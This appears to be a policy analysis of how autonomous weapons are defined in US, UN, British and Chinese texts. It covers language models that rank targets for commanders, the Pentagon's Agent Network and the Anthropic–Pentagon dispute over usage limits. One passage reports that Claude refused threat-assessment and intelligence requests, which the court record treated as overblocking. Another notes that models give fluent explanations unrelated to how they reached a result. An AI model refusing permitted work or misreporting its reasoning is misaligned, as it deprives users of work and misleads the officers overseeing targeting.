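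A practical way to choose between these readings is to check whether the swarm can distinguish the original tanks from others. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the launch, the swarm can distinguish them, and the commander's selection still holds. Without such tracking, the swarm can only search for vehicles of the right type. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search might cover a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which could include another unit's tanks. The swarm would then be selecting from a class of targets rather than a specific group, even if the search were limited to a fixed area.

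Whether the swarm counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous, the directive requires it to complete attacks within the limits of time, place and other conditions that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the commander meant to hit a formation in one place, the swarm should therefore get operator input before searching for scattered tanks, and end the attack if jamming prevents this. The rule's weakness is that the commander's intentions may have been vague. An order to "destroy the tanks in this sector" would allow the swarm to search for scattered tanks, while an order to "destroy this column" would not.

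### The overdue update

In NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House ordered the Secretary of War to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline was 3 September.

As of 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there were no public reports that the Pentagon had issued the update. On 16 September, Defense News still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the department's plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning a new directive. An unpublished version may exist, although the department cleared the 2023 directive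 for public release. The definitions above are therefore the latest publicly available.

NSPM-11 calls for an update to the directive that takes account of fast-changing AI and ensures the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not call for particular new definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the department would move too fast without thinking about the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned in 2022 to update the directive, was less worried. He said that the 2023 text was drafted to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He also favoured a law that would keep humans central to decisions about force. Just Security argued that the update should specify how tightly bounded a target group must be and where agents belong.

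The delay matters more because the department is reorganising around these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and its planners aim for it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### Definitions outside the United States

The closest thing to an international definition comes from a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that can "select and engage" a target after activation, much as the US directive does.

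States then argued over whether to add the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, calls this one of the most debated issues of a 2025 session. Each function added to the definition is another condition a weapon must meet to be covered. A state could load the appearance of enemy tanks into a drone, then claim that its own staff had identified the targets and that the definition did not cover the drone, even though the drone found and attacked each tank by itself.

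The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December restored the word "identify" to its definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group's chair added a paragraph to address concern that this would narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. He also removed a definition of "lethal". A later version, quoted by Sari, refers to "functionally integrated technological components". This wording is helpful when autonomy lies in a network rather than in any one weapon. For example, a language model on a distant server might count as such a component if it passed targets directly to a launcher.

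The wording, by then in paragraph 25 of the group's draft report, remained unsettled almost to the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists suggestions from the chair on that paragraph dated 31 August 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting for the review conference.

Paragraph 25 helps classify two of the hard cases, the swarm and the Altius. According to another UN transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves. The paragraph still covers a system that picks from a category or class, so the swarm that searches for any tank in the area would count as autonomous. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers the Altius. The chair's explanation refers to systems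 that have the relevant capability and are in use, and Nigeria's delegate said in a further UN transcript that the paragraph focuses on a system's capacity. The paragraph could therefore cover a drone that waits for consent only because of an order. But if its operators choose every target themselves, a state could argue that it is being used outside the paragraph.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long defined autonomous weapons broadly. Its 2021 position describes them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, which includes many existing air-defence systems. In August 2026, the ICRC called the characterization in paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it (ICRC, 2026).

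Britain has no official definition of autonomous weapon systems, and in 2024 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt one. Ministry of Defence doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction, a far more demanding test than selecting a target. Government policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so the requirement applies whether or not a weapon counts as autonomous.

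China defined autonomous weapons narrowly in a 2018 paper for the UN group. The definition listed five features: lethality, no human intervention or control throughout the task, no way to stop the system once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what humans expect. In 2022 China applied those features to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and treated systems that stay under human control as acceptable. A ban on the unacceptable weapons would not affect most existing weapons, because few armies want a weapon they cannot stop.

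Suppose an army has a drone that circles over an area and attacks any radar that matches its stored signatures, while its crew watches and can call it back.

| Definition | Is the drone autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, and operator-supervised | The drone picks the individual radar |
| UN paragraph 25 | Yes, on the chair's explanation | It chooses within a category |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Yes | It applies force without a person choosing the target |
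| British doctrine, 2017 | No | It matches signals and does not understand a commander's intent |
| China's "unacceptable" category | No | The crew can stop it |

Governments can therefore agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" while disagreeing about whether a particular drone is one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a lorry is a military objective only if forces are using it for military purposes, which is much harder to establish with a sensor.

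### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations.

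About 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The wording of paragraph 25 is therefore more valuable than it would be under majority voting, because the states that oppose a treaty also accepted it. The wording is not binding, however, and the expert group has until 2028 to turn it into rules.

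## Language models that propose targets and plans

A language model that sends a commander a list of targets falls outside both the US directive and the UN group's paragraph 25 if a person has to act before anything is fired. It can still determine much of what gets attacked. Just Security points out that AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after firing, and that in future autonomy may lie more in a network of platforms than in any one weapon.

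### Choices made before the commander sees anything

In US joint doctrine, targeting starts with the commander's objectives, which staff turn into candidate targets. Suppose a commander wants to cut an enemy brigade's fuel supply for a week, and the headquarters has connected a language model to its intelligence databases and planning software. Sixty sites in the area might hold fuel, and the commander receives a list of five.

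| Step | What the system does | What it settles before the commander looks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sends drones to photograph some areas before others | A depot that nobody photographs may never reach the list |
| Summarise | Condenses 2,000 reports into a paragraph per site | Which doubts survive the summary |
| Identify | Labels 20 of the 60 sites as military fuel depots | The other 40 drop out |
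| Rank | Orders the 20 by military value and risk | How much fuel justifies how much danger to people nearby |
| Match | Pairs each depot with an available weapon | A depot falls down the list if the only weapon in range would also hit homes |
| Draft | Writes up the best five, with reasons | The commander compares 5 sites and not 60 |

The search for targets is easy to overlook because it happens before any target has been identified. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has built the basic algorithms for a system that creates surveillance tasks and allocates them as targets or aircraft become available. A UK government case study reports a demonstration at a NATO exercise. Such a system influences what a headquarters can know, and an officer who checks a target list cannot tell from it which places the drones did not search.

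A language model matters most when it writes summaries. Suppose two informants disagree about whether the army still uses a warehouse. If the model writes "fuel lorries seen at warehouse", the summary is true but omits the disagreement. Other software may recognise images, rank targets and match weapons to them, and the language model may then write the reasons for a ranking it did not produce. Those reasons can be persuasive without describing what determined the ranking.

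How much autonomy a model has in ranking targets depends on who set the weights. If staff officers fixed a formula for weighing fuel against danger to civilians, they made that choice in advance, much as an agency does when it sets an income limit. If they only told the model to rank the sites by military value, nobody chose how to weigh the two.

*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, opens with an imagined team of drones that has found a target, worked out the safest route, chosen the platform for the strike and calculated the probability of success. The drones then stop, because the next decision belongs to a person. BAE presents this as autonomy within firm limits. The person does control whether the strike happens, but only by approving or rejecting the drones' plan.

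### Who selects from a model's list?

The US directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for engagement. If the officer approves the second of the five depots, either the officer identified that depot as something to attack, or the model did and the officer consented.

The case for treating approval as selection starts from the words "for engagement". The depot is only a candidate until the officer approves it. Commanders have always worked from lists that other people prepared, and few would say that the analyst who added a depot to a list had selected it for attack. The officer may also have information that the model lacks, such as a plan for friendly troops to capture the depot on Thursday and use the fuel. The directive's text also supports this side, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon find potential targets and point them out. Finally, a careful approver can catch a wrong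 entry on the list, which is the mistake most likely to kill civilians.

The opposing case is that selecting means choosing from a range of options, and that whoever sets the range does most of the choosing. The officer can reject any of the five depots but can't approve any of the 55 sites the model left out. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on the conduct of war, uses "selected" in this sense. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. Britain is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not. If the model left out an isolated depot because of a bad summary, the officer might in good faith choose the depot of the five that posed the least danger to civilians, without considering the safer target.

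Language models are also less comparable to human staff than they seem when a commander asks why a site is missing from a list. An analyst can remember the reason or admit to having forgotten the site. A language model will give a fluent answer, but it generates that answer when asked, and the answer may have little to do with how the list came about.

Neither argument is right about every list. On the account of a decision used earlier, the officer selected the depot if the officer settled the matter for reasons they could give and could have settled it differently. For a target list, that depends on the time available, the alternatives shown and the evidence within reach. Here are three ways in which the headquarters could present the same depot:

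| | Single prompt | Short list | Open file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 seconds | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Alternatives | Approve or refuse | Five ranked depots | Five depots, plus the 55 rejected sites with reasons |
| Evidence | One paragraph | A paragraph and a recent image for each | Original reports, dated images and an analyst to question |
| Who selected? | The model | The model set the range and the officer chose within it | The officer |

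Access to the evidence probably matters most, because an officer with 40 minutes and a single paragraph can do little except reread it. Seeing alternatives matters too. An officer asked only to approve or refuse an attack on a depot can correctly judge whether anything is wrong with that target without considering whether it is the right one to attack. The difficult case is when the officer chooses from a short list drawn up by the model. Calling the officer the operator who "selected" the target is then accurate about the last step but misleading about the earlier ones.

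Lack of time is partly a staffing problem. At the Pentagon's reported pace for the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, reviewing each target for 40 minutes would take about 227 hours, or the work of 23 officers on ten-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find 23 officers, though perhaps not 23 with the authority to approve a strike. However, more reviewers would not help with a mobile missile launcher that will drive off in five minutes. For such targets, commanders have to decide beforehand what kinds of target their forces may attack, where and when. This is a real human decision, but it covers only a class of target, and the system selects the individual launcher.

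A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, asks what standard a commander must meet when an AI system has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes under 90 seconds. The contributor concludes that published Australian doctrine has not yet set such a standard.

In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, Solomon argues that Directive 3000.09 does not fully address language models that shape targeting before any force is used. She proposes that no model be allowed to independently nominate or prioritise targets, start or approve a use of force, or change the rules of engagement. A designated official would have to approve a model's output before anyone used it. In a crisis or for strategic planning, that official would be at least a lieutenant colonel or the equivalent, and a log would record the prompt, the output and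 a brief justification.

The proposal usefully treats nomination and ranking as acts that need their own authority. But its remedy is still approval of the finished output, so a list produced by a model would comply as long as an officer signed it. The log would also need to include the sites the model rejected, because an investigator with only the prompt and the output could check the five depots the officer saw but would learn nothing about the other 55.

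### The revised US doctrine

The latest public edition of the US joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders know the April 2026 revision only through Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV. The revision contrasts today's "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" with future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor.

The doctrine's phrase describes who initiates an action, while "human in the loop" normally refers to who approves it. If an officer started a search for fuel depots and let the system attack whatever it found, a human would have initiated the action, but no human would have approved the attacks. If a model instead raised an alert that nobody had asked for and waited for an officer's consent, the AI would have initiated the action with a human fully in the loop. The doctrine's description of the future, as Bloomberg quotes it,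 could cover either this second, fairly cautious arrangement or a system that strikes while someone monitors it.

Other passages suggest that its drafters at least considered the stronger version. A new chapter on the future of targeting says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast doesn't authorise anything, and an autonomous weapon would still have to go through the directive's reviews.

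According to Bloomberg, the rest of the doctrine is more cautious. It tells forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever tools they use. A ranked list expresses priorities, so commanders are responsible for a ranking that a model may have produced. They have good reason to ask how the ranking was done, but the doctrine apparently sets no standard for a sufficient answer.

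In response to Bloomberg, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement is about present practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. What it covers depends on the meaning of "critical", which the official did not define. Approving a strike is surely critical. If dropping 55 sites from a list is not, the statement is true of all three arrangements in the table above, including the one in which the officer has a paragraph to read and 90 seconds to decide.

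Models can also take targets off a list. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. After the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule it out, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Drone Wars UK campaigns against such systems, so it has no motive to exaggerate this one's merits. A check like this is easier to defend than a ranking, provided that it only adds objections. If officers come to treat the absence of a flag as clearance, the check becomes another way for targets to be approved without a person deciding to approve them.

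### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies technology for coordinating the agents. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, lists predictive targeting and operational planning among the intended uses and says humans supervise the agents.

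According to the announcement, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is also what the Pentagon says about its AI in general. But the agents scan without being asked, so they determine which developments a commander hears about and which responses appear as options. A commander who picks from those options is in the same position as the officer with the short list, or a worse one. On one reading of the April doctrine, agents that bring up a target unasked have already initiated an action.

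The promised speed could help or harm the commander's judgment, depending on how the commander uses the time saved. If the agents do in seconds what took analysts a day, a commander could spend the rest of the day examining the options. The department instead describes the saving as a shorter time "to identify a critical development and act". It promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout but gives no measure the network must meet, such as how often the best option is missing from the list or how long commanders spend examining an option.

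Opinions differ on whether current agents can do this work. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP. He argued in 2025 that a language model does limited computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it will inevitably make things up when a task needs more computation than that. The argument is stronger for a single answer than for an agent, which can produce many more fragments and pass calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, said he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

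In the article, an unnamed Defense Department intelligence security official outside the programme welcomed the chance for staff to build their own agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If this one official is right, a commander may receive options from agents whose error rates nobody knows.

Congress has so far questioned the military use of AI more than it has legislated on it. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass laws itself, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Military Times. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), unlike the weapons directive, lists decision-support systems alongside autonomous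 targeting tools as sources of concern. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. None was a serving official who could have explained how commanders review a list.

### British plans

Britain's requirement of "context-appropriate human involvement" comes from the 2022 policy document *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials now want that involvement to be optional, according to a passage of the newspaper's report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but indicated machines might make targeting decisions themselves in exceptional circumstances. The usual argument concerns Britain's adversaries, who one official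 said "won't care about having a human in the loop", as quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

The UK government may have gone further in its Defence Investment Plan of 30 June. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that, under the plan, some weapons would choose targets without a person authorising each strike. MiGFlug sells flights in fighter jets, and its blog is weak evidence that national policy has changed. Designing weapons with this capability would also be a smaller step than permitting forces to use it.

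Most of Britain's current work on AI in targeting concerns the steps before weapons are used, whereas that debate is about the weapons themselves. The Digital Targeting Web is a planned set of services to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says that it will combine data from many sources into a shared picture, support automation and machine learning, and let Britain act faster than its adversaries. In a hypothetical example from POST, the UK Parliament's research office, a navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data on the rest go automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

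This example makes approval look easy because the drones are machines and they are attacking. Deciding to stop them takes little more than confirming the threat, and doesn't require 55 alternatives. The fuel depots are harder because nothing forces the commander to attack any particular one, so more of the decision lies in choosing which depots to consider.

Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* reports that Project Asgard, the army's part of the web, has already used what a reporter at an official briefing called "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools". The article also quotes The i Paper's report that Asgard keeps a human in the loop but is technically capable of running without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. Asgard is therefore capable of more autonomy than it is permitted,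 and a policy change could remove that limit without any new engineering.

British policy has the same gap as the American directive. It requires human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but a network that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon. Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's statements on AI weapons are "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is fair for recommendation tools, for which the policy sets no clear requirement, but too harsh for weapons, since the policy at least rules out having no human involvement at all.

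People inside British defence disagree about whether any of this is new. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, aims to describe the human and procedural side of modern targeting, which it says has had far less attention than the technology. According to the UK Defence Journal, the paper found no consensus on how much the targeting web changes, and one senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of the policy, but software can take over more of the work leading up to a strike's approval even if the rules on who approves it stay the same.

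The paper recommends changing how commanders delegate authority so that operations can be fast and large, while keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards. Those aims conflict if delegation means that more junior officers approve target lists with less time and less access to the original intelligence. The paper also warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time could squeeze out human judgment. Such a goal rewards officers for approving targets, and a model that produces a longer list makes the goal easier to reach.

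### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made their firmest promises about human control where the stakes are highest. Small differences in the wording of these promises change how much of a model's work each one covers.

| Commitment | Key words | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
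| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | What counts as control and involvement |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before the decision |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | How the President reached the decision |

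The two 2022 statements are the broadest because they include the word "informing". If a model summarised satellite warnings for a president, that could count as an action critical to informing the decision, so a human would have to be involved. Neither statement specifies how, so an officer who glances at the summary before forwarding it would meet the requirement as well as one who checks it against the raw data. The three governments made their joint statement in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is a political promise with no means of verification.

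The understanding between Biden and Xi matters because China joined it, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could assess whether an attack was under way, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft possible responses, and a leader who chose one of those responses would still have kept human control over the decision. The two governments did not publish a definition of control or a way to check each other's systems.

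The American statute is a declaration of policy, but it has more legal weight than a joint statement. Its phrase about positive human actions concerns carrying out an order. The statute also covers the validation of messages from those in command, which guards against forged or mistaken orders. It doesn't restrict a model's role in advising the President on whether to give an order.

The United States has had less success in getting other countries to accept the broad version. In February 2023 it proposed a political declaration on military AI that contained nearly the same sentence as the previous year's joint statement. The version that other states endorsed that November left the sentence out.

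These promises would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which hardly anyone proposes. Language models are more likely to be used for advice. A president who believed that missiles were approaching might have only minutes to respond, with a warning assessment and a few prepared options, much like the officer with the short list. Solomon cites simulated crises in which language models misread an opponent and recommended nuclear strikes, so their advice could be seriously wrong. A commitment that covered such advice would have to specify which warning data must reach the President's advisers without passing through a model, and who may add an option that the model left out.

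## Limits on autonomy in contracts with model suppliers

Neither US law nor Pentagon policy fully settles how much a language model may do without a person's approval, but a supplier's terms can add a limit. For example, a contract can bar the customer from connecting a model to a weapon that fires without approval, even where the Pentagon's weapons directive would allow it. The restriction applies until the parties change the contract or the customer finds another supplier.

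Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude contained two such limits. The Department of War's attempt to remove them led to lawsuits in two courts.

### How the dispute unfolded

The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the department's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The department had not treated those limits as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

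In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply it.

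Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law applied only to contractors' work for the department.

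Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning his research chief, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." Lin found that email hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum of 2 March, in which he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

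| | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for public criticism | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
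| What followed | The ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin held that the department could choose any AI supplier but could not punish one for criticising the government. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate"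 too broadly, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in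 three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was public by early December 2026.

Michael's position had not changed either. On 20 November he said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a CNBC interview.

### Fully autonomous, by two definitions

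Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The Pentagon considers a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

Both definitions cover Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone if nobody can call it back. The directive also counts as autonomous a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. Amodei's definition might not, because the sailor's role means humans are not "entirely" out of the loop.

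His definition is therefore narrower than the Pentagon's. The directive would require a senior review of a supervised drone that searches for vehicles to attack, but Anthropic might not consider that drone fully autonomous. The scope of the usage policy's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is also somewhat unclear. A gun that destroys only missiles may not be lethal, and "warfare" could include a network in which no single weapon is autonomous.

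Neither phrase clearly covers a model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve, even if the officer has only 90 seconds for each target. Amodei supported using the models for operational planning, and the military continued to use Anthropic's models in the Iran campaign after the talks failed, according to the CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker. So even if the department had accepted both exceptions, Claude could still have done much of the target selection.

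### Anthropic's reasons and the government's

Amodei objected to using today's models to run autonomous weapons because he considered them too unreliable. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He argued that mistakes would endanger American troops and civilians, that without proper oversight the weapons could not match the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist yet. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but by his account it did not accept.

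His case against mass domestic surveillance depended less on reliability. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He was worried about this use, which an "any lawful use" clause would have permitted.

The government's main argument was about who had authority over military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the President and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was accurate, the two sides disagreed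 more about who could forbid these uses than about whether the department would pursue them.

A further, practical argument was that commanders need to know a system will work when they call on it. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department telephone the company in real time if it needed an exception. His March memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes an argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that doesn't depend on sabotage, which is that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people relying on it.

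The appeals court found some support for this in Claude's behaviour. According to PJ Media, the record described the model refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted accounts of violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

The government's best example, the telephone call, is an argument only against making commanders ask a company for exceptions, because a commander under attack cannot wait for an answer. If both sides settled a limit before deployment, commanders could plan around it and use another system for the excluded task. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is also very different from commanding an army, especially when the buyer can go elsewhere and the seller has offered to help it switch.

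Anthropic's position also has a weakness. Whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon depends on evidence, which others besides the supplier can gather. Under a fixed prohibition, the company would keep the final judgment even if the department's tests showed that a later model was safe enough.

Michael has since described Anthropic's terms as much broader, telling CNBC that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His account appears to conflict with Lin's order, in which only the two exceptions were still in dispute.

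### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI said the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates the safety software around them. OpenAI also said that employees with security clearances would be involved.

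Anthropic's terms set their own limit on autonomy, while OpenAI's rely on the government's rules. The weapons directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so OpenAI's wording might allow a weapon that attacks without such approval if it has passed the directive's reviews. OpenAI said that its agreement referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so the update that the White House has ordered would not loosen the contract.

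The cloud restriction is more concrete. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, so the model can't choose that drone's targets in flight. But a model in the cloud can still send coordinates to a connected launcher, with or without a person's approval.

In an internal message that the press later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the department's business, so his verdict is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

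A supplier has little control over how its model is used once customers hold their own copies, as with Meta's Llama models. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military and warfare uses, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own equipment, including inside a weapon. Meta can object to a use it learns about, but it has no technical means of confining the model to a particular network.

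### Supplier clauses in NSPM-11

The national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 turned part of the government's argument into policy. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

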